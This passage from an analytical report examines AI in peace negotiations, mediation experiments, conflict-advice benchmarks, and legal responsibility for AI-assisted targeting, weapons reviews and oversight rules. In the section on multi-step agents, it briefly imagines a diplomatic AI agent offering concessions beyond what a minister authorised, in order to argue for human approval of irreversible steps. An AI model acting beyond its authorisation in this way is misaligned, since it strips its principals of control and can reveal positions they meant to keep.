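| A | 10 | –3 | An assistant told only to strengthen Russia's position |
| B | 8 | 1 | A Russian assistant that also considers what Ukraine would accept |
| C | 6 | 6 | A mediator's assistant looking for the largest shared gain |

Ukraine would reject draft A. Draft B could end the war, so a one-sided tool can still reduce suffering, particularly if it persuades its user to drop demands that the other side will never accept. But Ukraine gains so little from draft B that a small improvement in its military position could make fighting attractive again. One language model could write all three drafts in the same reasonable tone, so the recipient can't tell from the style whose interests a draft serves.

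Speed is another argument for AI drafting. Mark Freeman, who heads the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), a peacebuilding organisation in Spain, told NPR that quick framework agreements, with the details left for later, often work better than long comprehensive talks. He thinks AI could make them even faster. That would help most in the first weeks of a conflict, before the parties' positions harden. It would help less in Ukraine, where the war has continued despite dozens of proposals.

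### Strong and weak delegations

AI may be most useful to negotiators who have little help. *Diplomacy in the AI Era* (Foloppe, 2025), a master's thesis based partly on interviews with diplomats in Geneva, looks at missions of five or fewer diplomats. These missions struggle to read everything that larger delegations send them, and the UN often doesn't translate draft resolutions into a language they work in. Software that summarises and translates documents would let them take part in more of the talks.

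Some developers build tools with the same aim for people outside government. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) describes Akord.ai, a chatbot that a non-profit built from 1,500 documents about Sudan, with a focus on past peace agreements. It is for young Sudanese who want to contribute to peacebuilding but have no access to experienced negotiators.

Foloppe also warns that AI may widen the gap, because large delegations can afford better tools and more training. Suppose 300 pages of amendments arrive the night before a vote. AI can give a mission of four a summary it could not have written in time, which brings it closer to a mission of 40 in how much it can read. But the larger mission gets the summary too, and can still verify more because it has lawyers to check the summary against the text and spot the clause it left out.

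Secrecy gives some governments a further advantage. Andrew Reddie, a security researcher at Berkeley, told NPR that the United States publishes so much about itself that its adversaries have plenty of material for training AI to predict its behaviour. American diplomats have much less material when they simulate Russia.

### AI mediators in experiments

The best-known early experiment tested Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented in 2024 in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Small groups in Britain wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted several statements that the group might endorse, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. The system showed the group the statement with the best overall predicted ranking, collected criticisms and wrote a revised version. Participants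 preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups became less divided. But the human mediators were not professionals, and nobody had to give anything up by endorsing a statement.

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, came closer to a real negotiation. Their participants played an online seller whose customer says he received the wrong basketball jersey. The two have posted bad reviews of each other and have to settle the refund, the reviews and the apologies. Sellers could earn up to $3 extra for a good deal, but got no bonus if they walked away. The researchers randomly gave each of 164 sellers an AI mediator based on GPT-5, an untrained human mediator or no mediator.

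| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% |
| None | 59 | 54% |
| Untrained human | 50 | 58% |

The AI mediator had the fewest failures, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Even if the gap between AI and human mediators is real, detecting it reliably would take more than 300 disputes in each group.

The AI did calm the sellers, whose negative emotion fell from 0.24 before its messages to 0.18 afterwards on a scale from 0 to 1. Human mediators had no clear effect. Another language model scored the emotions, and its ratings matched people's moderately well for anger but not at all for fear. The AI also proposed a trade-off at 38 percent of its opportunities, compared with 7 percent for human mediators. For example, the buyer might get a refund, his top priority, in return for deleting the review that hurts the seller. When the two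 sides' priorities differed enough for such exchanges, the AI seemed to help them gain more in total, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Two features of the experiment make its results hard to generalise. The buyer was always an AI system, so no mediator had to mediate between two people. Both kinds of mediator could also see how much each side cared about each issue, which parties to a war usually hide from each other and often from the mediator.

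A mediator also has to judge when to speak. *CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten-turn conversations between characters from two countries, in which a clash of values breaks out somewhere from the third turn to the eighth. Six models had to name the turn at which a mediator should step in. Their accuracy ranged from 11 to 36 percent, although the paper's summary puts all six below 33 percent. Guessing would have been right about 17 percent of the time. Most of the models tended to choose an early turn regardless of what the characters said, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made five of the six less accurate.

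These results provide little evidence about the best current models, because all six models tested were small or old. Lee and colleagues also trained three of them on similar conversations, which raised their accuracy to between 92 and 98 percent. But GPT-4o-mini wrote all the conversations and was instructed to start each conflict at a set turn, so the trained models may have learned to recognise how it starts an argument. Timing in peace talks also involves more than choosing which sentence to interrupt. A mediator may wait weeks to present a draft because one side expects to capture a town first.

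### Advice for people in real conflicts

People in conflict zones already ask chatbots for advice, so IFIT has tested the advice they give. *AI on the Frontline* (Freeman and Bussemaker, 2025) tested six models on 26 June 2025 with one scenario each from Syria, Sudan and Mexico. Two teams of five IFIT researchers scored the advice from 0 to 10 on each of ten professional standards, such as learning about the situation before advising and warning of risks. IFIT's *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) repeated the test with the same scenarios in August 2026.

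| Model | 2025 score out of 100 | 2026 score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24.8 | 47.0 |
| Claude | 22.3 | 42.0 |
| Grok | 32.1 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek | 20.7 | 31.6 |
| Gemini | 37.8 | 30.6 |
| Mistral | 23.3 | 30.2 |

The average rose from about 27 to 37, but no model reached the pass mark of 50. Gemini fell from first place to fifth.

The main fault of chatbots in 2025 was giving advice too soon. If a village teacher asked how to persuade a militia to reopen a road, a mediator would first ask who commands the militia, whether anyone has already approached it, and what might happen to the teacher for trying. A chatbot that immediately produced a ten-point plan could get the teacher killed, even if every point was sensible in general.

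This fault may be fairly easy to reduce. In August 2025 IFIT added a paragraph to the prompt telling the models to follow basic mediation practices before giving advice. *Improving AI Conflict Resolution Capacities* (2025) reports that this reduced the main weaknesses, though IFIT still considered the models unreliable. The retest used a different scale, from –50 to 100, so its scores are not comparable with those in the table. IFIT wants developers to build such instructions into their products because a frightened user is unlikely to add them.

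The scores measure whether advice follows IFIT's idea of good practice, not whether the advice works. No human mediators took the test, so nobody knows whether an experienced one would score 90 or 60 on short written questions. With only three scenarios, one unusually good or bad answer can move a model's score by several points, which might explain some of Gemini's fall. The large gains by ChatGPT and Claude are more likely to be real.

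### From a basketball jersey to a ceasefire

The angry seller could trust the website to carry out the deal, but a commander who agrees to a ceasefire has to consider that the enemy may use the pause to rearm. CSIS identifies this lack of trust as the main reason peace deals fail. Monitors, outside guarantees and a gradual withdrawal might solve this problem where a calmer conversation does not, but a mediator has to persuade other governments to provide them.

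The experiments also ended when both sides accepted a deal. According to CSIS, most ceasefires have minor violations within 10 days, and larger failures tend to come after 65 to 193 days. A fair comparison of mediators would therefore need to follow agreements for at least six months. It would also need to cover splits within each side, because a negotiator may accept terms that commanders at the front refuse to obey.

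Finding trade-offs is the skill most likely to carry over. Wars involve many issues, and a tired mediator can overlook an exchange of, say, prisoners for access to a port. Software that suggests 20 exchanges is useful even if 18 are hopeless, as long as a mediator who knows the parties chooses among them. The effect on emotions is less likely to carry over, since a leader may show anger to impress followers at home.

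In *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation*, Ma, Su and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 fill in forms used by humanitarian negotiators, who bargain with armed groups for access to civilians. Negotiators use the forms to identify which facts and principles the parties agree on and the motives behind their demands. GPT-4 took seconds, whereas negotiators needed a week or more. On one case, its answers scored 0.93 out of 1 for similarity to practitioners' answers.

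That score is less impressive than it sounds, because the measure compares the general meaning of two texts, and texts on the same subject tend to score high. "The militia will let the convoy through" and "the militia won't let the convoy through" could score as very similar, although a driver who relied on the wrong one might die.

Ma and colleagues interviewed 13 experienced negotiators, who liked the idea of using AI to digest long documents and suggest arguments they had not considered. They also worried about Western bias and about relying on AI too much. One said the key part of the job was travelling around the region and meeting members of the armed groups at different levels. Software that produces an analysis in seconds leaves more time for those meetings, but a negotiator who spends a week on the analysis may learn things about the case that a quick reader would miss.

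### Confidentiality and trust

A mediator often knows things that could get people killed if they leaked, such as which commander is privately willing to stop fighting. Typing this into a commercial chatbot gives it to the supplier, and possibly to a court or intelligence service that can demand the supplier's records. Ma and colleagues found that some humanitarian negotiators were already using ChatGPT but did not understand the privacy rules well enough. Running an open model on the organisation's own computers would keep the information from the supplier, but it could still be exposed if a laptop were stolen.

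Commercial mediators have gone further in setting rules. A presentation published by UNCITRAL (2026), the UN's trade law body, describes a tool that works only from documents the parties upload, runs on private servers and deletes the data after five minutes of inactivity. The tool does not intervene in the sessions, and professionals check everything it produces. In June 2025, the International Bar Association issued the first guidelines specifically for AI in mediation. These safeguards suit companies in a contract dispute, which, unlike a rebel informant, can sue if someone breaks confidentiality.

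Secrets can also leak through the advice itself. Suppose a government publicly offers to pull its troops back 2 kilometres but tells the mediator it would accept 10, and the rebels privately need at least 8. A tool that knows both figures can propose 9 at once. But if the rebels know the tool has seen the government's limit, they can infer that the government would accept at least 9, and may hold out for more. Expecting this, the government may lie to the mediator about its limit. Human mediators face the same problem, but they can disguise what they know by proposing several figures over several meetings.

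A mediator could keep a separate session for each party and carry over only what that party allows. This protects each side's secrets but prevents the software from comparing their priorities, which is how the AI mediator in the jersey dispute found its trade-offs. The parties would have to decide how much secrecy to give up for better proposals, and they can only do that if the mediator tells them AI is involved.

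They may also distrust the supplier. A rebel group has good reason to doubt the neutrality of a model whose maker sells software to the army it is fighting, or to that army's allies. The Futures Lab, which built the Ukraine simulator, receives Pentagon funding. *AI and the Future of Mediation*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, reports that trust, confidentiality and the risk of misrepresenting the parties were central concerns at a workshop the lab held with the Doha Forum for more than 45 mediators and technology experts. The paper recommends starting with a small trial of a simulation tool that mediators control. Such a trial could use invented or historical cases, so that mediators could learn how the tool fails before giving it confidential information.

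## Who is responsible for a decision that AI shaped

Lawyers have worked out in much more detail who is responsible for a mistaken air strike than who is responsible for a leaked negotiating position or a bad peace deal. A hypothetical strike on a clinic shows how the rules apply to the people and organisations involved.

Suppose US forces destroy the clinic and kill ten patients and staff. The clinic is in a country that has joined the International Criminal Court (ICC). An armed group had stored ammunition in the building until five years earlier.

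- The intelligence agency that owns the target database received a report four years ago that the building had become a clinic, but never changed the entry.
- The supplier's software put the building on a list of 600 recommended targets and gave no warning that the entry was old.
- An analyst, who had ten minutes per target, confirmed that a building stood at the listed coordinates.
- A colonel read a one-page summary and approved the attack.
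- The general in command had asked for the 600 targets within three days, after reading an audit which found that one in 200 entries was really a civilian site.

| | Main legal test | Met? | A fact that could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Its forces or agencies broke an international rule | Probably | No feasible check would have revealed the clinic |
| Database owner's staff | A war crime, which generally requires intent and knowledge | Probably not | An official saw the clinic on the strike list and kept quiet |
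| Supplier | A defect in the product caused the deaths, and no defence applies | Uncertain | The military had specified the feature that caused the harm |
| Analyst | A war crime, as above | No | The analyst saw a red cross on the roof and passed the target anyway |
| Colonel | A war crime, as above | No | The analyst had told the colonel about the clinic |
| General | Subordinates committed a crime that the general should have prevented or punished | No | The colonel knowingly attacked a clinic and the general did nothing |

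### The state

A state is responsible under international law when its armed forces or other agencies break one of its international obligations, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Because the conceptual problems with military AI mainly concern individual responsibility, *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) examines state responsibility instead.

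The duty here is to do everything feasible to verify a target. The analyst and the colonel did not know about the agency's report, but they work for the same state as the agency, which had four years to pass it on. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) similarly argued that, in the case of the school in Minab, the use of outdated data showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. A government that breaks the laws of war owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation.

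Government lawyers could reply that, legally, an attack is judged on the information reasonably available to the people who planned it. That would be a strong defence if the clinic had opened the week before, but it is much weaker when the information had been in a government office for years.

The families would still struggle to collect anything. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) points out that international law gives civilians no individual remedy for what they lose in war. Their government could claim on their behalf, but no international court could hear the case unless the United States had accepted its jurisdiction. In US courts, the US government is immune from claims arising from combat in wartime, according to *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

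### The analyst, the colonel and the database staff

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the ICC, makes it a crime to direct an attack intentionally against civilians or a hospital. The analyst and the colonel intended to destroy ammunition, so neither committed this crime. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that Article 30 of the statute requires both intent and knowledge, so it does not cover people who foresee a possible harm and accept the risk. The ICC's judges kept to this strict reading in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader.

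War crimes of this kind almost always depend on the attacker's conduct, not on the number of deaths or any other result, as the military lawyer Geoffrey Corn (2024) explains in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability*. An officer who knowingly fires at a clinic commits a crime even if the shot misses, while the colonel did not commit one by killing ten people by mistake.

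Additional Protocol I is broader and covers attacks that "wilfully" cause death or serious injury. Lawyers usually take "wilfully" to include recklessness, according to an earlier article also called *War Torts* (Crootof 2016). A national court that used this standard could ask whether the colonel knew that the target lists contained old entries and signed anyway.

Even recklessness may be hard to prove against people who work with software. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises research by the legal scholar Marta Bo, who finds that most such cases would fail even a lowered standard of intent, because the machine changes what its users perceive. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and an analyst who sees a recommended target and no warning may never suspect a problem. Software that users trust can therefore make them harder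 to convict, whether or not that trust is justified.

The agency's staff present a different difficulty because they did nothing. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that criminal liability for failing to act seems to be limited to crimes defined by their result. That limit would exclude the Rome Statute's crimes of unlawful attack but not the parallel ones in Protocol I. A prosecutor would still have to show that an official realised people might die. An official with a backlog of 5,000 reports probably did not realise this, though an employer can discipline staff for ordinary negligence.

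### The general

The audit gave the general better warning than anyone else. If one in 200 entries is a civilian site, the risk at any single target is 0.5 percent, but the risk that at least one of the 600 strikes hits a civilian site is:

**1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰ = 95 percent**

The general could be almost sure that the campaign would hit civilians somewhere, but had no particular reason to suspect the clinic. Criminal courts usually examine one attack at a time, so that near-certainty does not count as knowledge about the clinic. A prosecutor who only had to prove recklessness would have a much better case.

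The general is not criminally liable under the doctrine of command responsibility, because the analyst and the colonel made an honest mistake and so committed no crime. The doctrine makes commanders liable if they knew, or should have known, that forces under their control were committing crimes or about to, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The audit would help to meet the "should have known" standard, which is lower than knowledge, but the doctrine also requires an underlying crime, according to an analysis at Rethinking SLIC.

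*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) uses the Gaza war to argue that judges should adapt command responsibility and the rules on helping others to commit crimes. Scharf and Bazzy prefer this to strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. Their approach would use existing courts and could reach the senior people who decide how an army uses its software. But judges would have to stretch the law after the event, and the Rome Statute requires them to interpret crimes strictly and give the accused the benefit of any ambiguity. A treaty amendment that covered reckless attacks would therefore be fairer, though much harder to obtain.

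### The supplier

The ICC can try only people, not companies, so the families would have to bring a civil claim against the supplier, most likely in the United States. US courts have long protected contractors that did what the government told them to do. Under *Boyle*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, a supplier of military equipment is not liable for a design defect if:

1. the government approved precise specifications;
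2. the equipment conformed to them;
3. the supplier warned the government about the dangers they involved.

Many products fall outside this protection, including most stock models and any feature that the specifications did not address. The Court gave the example of an air conditioner. If the government specifies only the cooling capacity, the maker can meet the contract and still include a safety feature that state law requires. A contract for targeting software might similarly specify 1,000 recommendations an hour but not how old the records can be.

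In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the US Supreme Court refused to extend the protection to everything a contractor does in a combat zone. In 2016, a Taliban operative employed at Bagram, a US base in Afghanistan, built a bomb there and killed five people. An injured soldier sued the contractor, Fluor, for failing to supervise the man as the military required. The Court ruled six to three that federal law did not block the claim, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised Fluor's conduct.

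Another decision makes it harder for contractors to escape a lawsuit early. Manfredi (2026), in *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor "Immunity" Are Not Immediately Appealable*, explains that following government orders is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. A contractor who loses that argument before trial must therefore wait until the case ends to appeal. By then, the families suing over the clinic might have obtained documents about what the software showed its users.

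Neither case involved AI or an attack by US forces. Courts still block claims that challenge the military's own decisions, so the clinic's families would have to challenge the software's design rather than the choice of target. They would also have to prove that the missing warning caused the deaths, even though a government agency supplied the wrong entry and a colonel gave the order. The dissenting judges in *Hencely* objected that such cases could expose sensitive combat documents. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could restore broader protection by statute, as it once did for contractors in atomic weapons tests.

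### The responsibility gap

Better laws would not help if nobody deserved blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could choose what to do. With ordinary machines, the maker passes control to the user by providing instructions. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, the user is responsible, but if it explodes, the maker is.

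Machines that learn make it harder to assign responsibility, because they change their own rules during use. Matthias imagines an elevator that learns from the traffic in a building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The maker could not have predicted this, and the owner did not choose it. Machines that learn by trial and error inevitably make errors, so nobody can promise to eliminate them. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

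In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets. He believes that a war can be just only if someone can answer for each death, because the dead person's family is owed an explanation and killing enemies without one treats them like vermin. He considers three candidates for this responsibility and rejects each. The programmers may have disclosed the weapon's limits, and they cannot control what it learns later, any more than parents can control their grown children. The commander did not choose the target. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

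He adds that a version of the problem remains when a person makes the final decision but depends on AI. His example is a fighter pilot who fires based on software that marks other aircraft on his display as friendly or hostile.

People could have corrected the outdated record, so the clinic is not a clear case of this gap. It is closer to what Blanchard and Bruun call the "many hands" problem, in which an outcome reflects decisions by many people at different stages. The gap would be clearer if a classifier had labelled the clinic an ammunition store because of patterns that not even its developers could explain, though someone would still have chosen to use the classifier.

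### Replies to the gap

Fielding an unreliable system can itself be blameworthy, even if no one could have predicted the particular error. The general knew that some entries were wrong and still demanded 600 targets in three days. Matthias similarly allows in a footnote that the elevator's maker might be to blame for selling it without proper warnings. He calls this a different point, and blame for taking a risk does differ from blame for a death. The general would have taken the same risk if, by luck, no strike had hit a civilian. But most people would still think the general owed an answer to the families of those killed.

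This reply fails if everyone was careful. Suppose the army had tested the software for two years, corrected every error it found and checked each target with fresh images, and a strange failure still killed ten people. Perhaps nobody would deserve blame. Sparrow accepts that such accidents happen in any war, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible for the deaths they cause.

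Commanders already answer for things they do not fully control. An artillery officer accepts that some shells will land off target, and Sparrow admits that autonomous weapons are comparable as long as autonomy means only unpredictability. He thinks the comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its targets. But soldiers also choose targets, learn, and surprise their superiors, and a commander is still responsible for training and supervising them. Unlike a weapon, though, a soldier can also be guilty. In the clinic case, the analyst and the colonel can be guilty, so Sparrow's objection is weaker against decision support than against a weapon that acts alone.

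In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever a machine does. Victims' families would then know who was responsible, and that person would have a strong reason to insist on testing. But volunteering for blame does not make someone guilty, so accepting it could justify a resignation or a public apology but hardly a prison sentence. The arrangement would also mean little if the person expected never to face consequences.

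A more practical reply is that the gap is mostly a lack of proof or political will. If investigators can see what the software displayed, who read it and what they knew, they can often find someone at fault, which is why record-keeping matters. But governments must also want to find out who was at fault. Nine months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon had not published its findings. Mistaken strikes without AI also often end without a conviction, so AI has created a new gap only where it makes fault harder to find. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further. It rejects Sparrow's argument and holds that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle.

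These replies are mostly convincing for decision support. Someone could nearly always have corrected a record, allowed more time or bought a safer tool. Failing to do so is often blameworthy but not criminal, so the larger gap is between what people deserve blame for and what courts can punish.

### Blame for the nearest person

Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. That part protects the driver, whereas the nearest operator of an automated system protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame.

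Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators, thinking there was too much water, switched off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks a front-page headline blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but managers had ignored earlier problems with the filters, and designers had built a control room where the operators couldn't see the information they needed.

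In the clinic case, the analyst is most likely to be blamed, even though the analyst had ten minutes, the agency had four years, and the general set the deadline. Official policy could make this more likely. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with "the human operator and the chain of command", not the software. That position is legally sound and includes commanders, but an investigation that starts with the operator may stop there. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, warn that bias, system errors and speed can all distort accountability when people and machines work together.

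A former legal adviser at the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Lyngaas that investigators should ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and any AI output. They could ask this about each person involved, considering what that person could have learned and changed in the time available. The analyst might sometimes escape blame, but one who had an afternoon to check and an online map, and still passed the clinic, would deserve a good deal of it.

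### Paying without proof of fault

Civil liability could help the families even if no one is guilty. Crootof's 2016 article proposes that states pay for "war torts", serious violations of international humanitarian law that autonomous weapons may commit without any person acting wilfully. She compares these weapons to the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which accidentally injured so many strangers that courts developed new rules on compensation. She argues for strict liability, so victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless.

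Crootof's 2022 article extends the idea to all civilian harm in armed conflict. At present, no one is liable for harm that is lawful and unintended, however many civilians it affects. Crootof wants states to pay for harm from both lawful and unlawful acts, while courts continue to try war crimes separately. *Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024) supports letting civilians bring civil claims. It argues that states' near-total immunity rests on policy considerations rather than legal theory, and that those considerations don't justify it.

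Strict liability suits AI particularly well because the families would not need to explain how the software worked. They would only have to show that a US strike caused the deaths and that the victims were civilians. It would also give states a reason to prevent mistakes, and that reason would be stronger the more they had to pay for each death. Suppose three of the 600 strikes hit civilian sites and kill ten people each. Checking every target for two more hours, at $100 an hour, would cost $120,000 and prevent 24 of the 30 deaths.

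| Payment per death | Compensation avoided | Net saving from the checks |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | –$120,000 |
| $5,000 | $120,000 | $0 |
| $500,000 | $12 million | $11.88 million |

A small payment would be little more than a fee for killing people. Even a large one might not influence a general who is short of time, because the checks take 1,200 staff hours now and another department would make the payment years later. The general's own budget or promotion would have to depend on the result.

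The biggest obstacle is getting states to agree to pay. Crootof notes that governments have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for environmental damage, but few have entered into force. States at war would be even less willing to compensate people on the enemy's side, and many armed groups could not pay. A government could start alone with a narrower promise to compensate anyone its forces harm when they mistake a civilian site for a military one. The money would cover the survivors' treatment, but paying it would not condemn the general's decision, so the scheme could not replace criminal or political accountability.

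### Concessions, warnings and leaks

In diplomacy, most accountability is political. Suppose a language model summarises a draft ceasefire and leaves out a clause that lets enemy troops keep a border crossing. The delegation signs, and the troops later attack through it. The negotiator should have read the full text, and the minister who approved it answers to the legislature and voters. Victims on either side would rarely have anyone to sue.

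Blaming the software would not usually free the state from the agreement. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can sometimes withdraw its consent because of an error about an essential fact, but not if its own conduct contributed to the error. Failing to read a clause would almost certainly count as contributing.

Ratification, in which a state formally accepts a treaty after signing it, provides another chance to find the mistake. It also spreads responsibility, because ministers can point out that the legislature approved the text. But ceasefires often take effect on signature. Governments may also keep negotiating records secret for decades, so legislators may see the final clause without learning that a model suggested it. The minister should still have to explain the concession, whether a person or a model drafted it.

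Blame is harder to assign when officials misread a warning. If a forecast gives a province a 5 percent chance of mass killing and killing follows, the forecast was not necessarily wrong, because events given a 5 percent chance should happen about one time in 20. Officials should be judged on whether they responded sensibly to a 5 percent risk. Governments rarely have a legal duty to act, but genocide is an exception. In Bosnia's case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice held in 2007 that a state's duty to prevent genocide begins when it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. A credible AI forecast could help show that a government should have known of the risk, although its duty also depends on how much influence it had over the killers.

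A leaked negotiating position often has an identifiable source. A diplomat who pastes a party's secret limit into a commercial chatbot may have broken secrecy laws or an employer's rules, and the supplier may have broken its contract if it let the information leak. But the person most at risk, such as a commander who had privately offered to stop fighting, has no contract with either of them. If the diplomat works for the UN, immunity will usually prevent a claim in national courts. Secrecy may also prevent the commander from ever learning where the leak came from.

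### When a model acts in several steps

So far, a person has approved each important action, but software agents can carry out a series of actions towards a goal. In the clinic case, an agent might find the building, request a satellite image, write the target file, reserve an aircraft and give the colonel a finished plan. The colonel's legal position would be much the same, but all the evidence would have come from one system. Small errors would also build up from step to step, as they do when armed forces link several algorithms.

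If the agent could also launch the attack, it would be part of an autonomous weapon system. Responsibility would then depend on who activated it, what limits they set and whether anyone had a real opportunity to stop it, which a supervisor with two seconds to react would not have. Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes Marta Bo's example of a weapon that is programmed to attack tanks but attacks a bus full of civilians. Someone who sees the bus, has time to stop the attack and does nothing is far more blameworthy than the analyst, who never knew about the clinic. But the Rome Statute's crimes of unlawful attack may not cover a failure to act.

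AI agents used in diplomacy could cause similar trouble. An agent that handles routine messages might offer the other side a larger troop withdrawal than the minister had authorised. The offer would probably not bind the state, but it would reveal what the government might accept, and blaming the agent would not undo that. Armed forces and foreign ministries could let agents search, compare and draft freely, but require a named person to approve any irreversible step, such as firing a weapon or sending an offer. That person would need enough time and independent evidence to refuse. Otherwise, they would take the blame for a decision they had little chance to stop.

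## Oversight by armed forces, legislatures and suppliers

Armed forces largely decide how much time and evidence a person has when approving a strike. Legislators can set requirements for armed forces, and suppliers can attach conditions to their products. Rules that prevent or reveal mistakes are especially important because courts can punish few of the people behind a mistaken strike.

### Weapons reviews and tests

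In a weapons review, a state checks whether a new weapon or method of warfare is lawful before its forces use it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the Protocol to carry out these reviews. The United States has not joined, but it reviews weapons under its own policy. Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright and whether its normal use would break other rules. For example, the normal use of a rocket too inaccurate to aim at a military target would break those rules.

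This procedure suits software badly because software, unlike a shell, can change after the review. The Pentagon replaced the language models inside Maven in 2026, and a review of the version with Claude would not cover later versions. It is also debatable whether a program that only sorts images and ranks sites is a weapon or method of warfare. It probably should count once staff rely on it to choose whom to attack, because its errors can then kill people. A review could catch a design fault, such as targeting software that ignores the no-strike list, but it could not have caught the old entry for the school in Minab, which was a fault in the data.

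Tests can show how often software is wrong, provided that the cases come from the place where forces will use it. Suppose a commander wants to be 95 percent sure that fewer than one in 200 suggested targets are civilian sites. Even if the software makes no mistakes at all, testers need about 600 cases, because a system that is wrong one time in 200 would still have a 5 percent chance of a perfect score:

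**0.995⁶⁰⁰ = 5 percent**

A region with different buildings or weather would need another 600. The test files should also include outdated records, because otherwise software that treats every record as accurate will pass.

The US defence act for 2026 already requires a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Several senators want more specific tests. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares their bills and finds that Adam Schiff's has the most comprehensive rules, including tests in realistic settings with civilians present. Elissa Slotkin's would allow certain autonomous weapons only if they make errors no more often than trained people do. But as with deaths per strike, a lower error rate can still mean more errors in total if the software handles many more targets.

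The Senate's draft defence bill would give much of the testing to the Pentagon's operational testing office, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last updated in January 2023. It requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". According to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons" either.

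The directive covers weapon systems, so it does not clearly reach decision support. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon does include systems that cue or rank targets for an operator, and a lawyer could argue that Maven becomes part of such a weapon when it sends firing orders straight to an artillery unit. But this reading would add little scrutiny, because semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior officials' approval, as many autonomous ones do. Software that only produces a list of targets seems to fall outside the directive. Lyngaas found in May 2026 that the law makes commanders responsible for their decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the targeting process they may use AI.

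A policy is also easier to change than a law. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Senator Mark Kelly has proposed writing the 2023 version into law, which would prevent a president from weakening it by memo.

### Pace, old records and logs

Once a war has started, four rules could help, and each misses something that another might catch.

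| Rule | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A daily limit on approvals, based on the number of reviewers | Mistakes that reviewers would notice with more time | Mistakes that all the reviewers share |
| A warning on records that nobody has checked recently | Buildings whose use has changed | New entries that were wrong from the start |
| A second source from outside the target database | Wrong entries, old or new | Errors that both sources copied from the same place |
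| A log of each suggestion and approval | Nothing before the strike, but it lets investigators trace a mistake | Facts that nobody entered in the system |

The best-known figure on pace, from an essay at War on the Rocks, a defence policy site, is that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That is true only if one person makes all the decisions in turn, so a limit on pace should depend on the number of reviewers. If two people had to spend 30 minutes each on every target, the 20 reviewers in the earlier example could approve 240 a day, and a commander who wanted 1,000 would need 84 reviewers.

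Commanders could exempt immediate threats from the limit, such as a missile launcher about to fire, as long as they recorded each exemption so that an inspector could see whether they had started to call every target urgent. The limit would replace a natural one, the difficulty of gathering and analysing data. Michael Kurilla, who led CENTCOM until 2025, said this difficulty had once slowed operations in Afghanistan. His command later built a system for attacking more than 1,000 targets a day, "with the capacity to do even more".

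Pace also matters, Hehir argues, because the proportionality rule applies to each strike separately. An army could carry out 1,000 lawful strikes in a day and kill thousands of civilians without any single strike being excessive. More careful review of each target would not prevent that. Someone would have to compare the whole campaign's expected toll with what the government hopes to achieve, and have the authority to slow the campaign.

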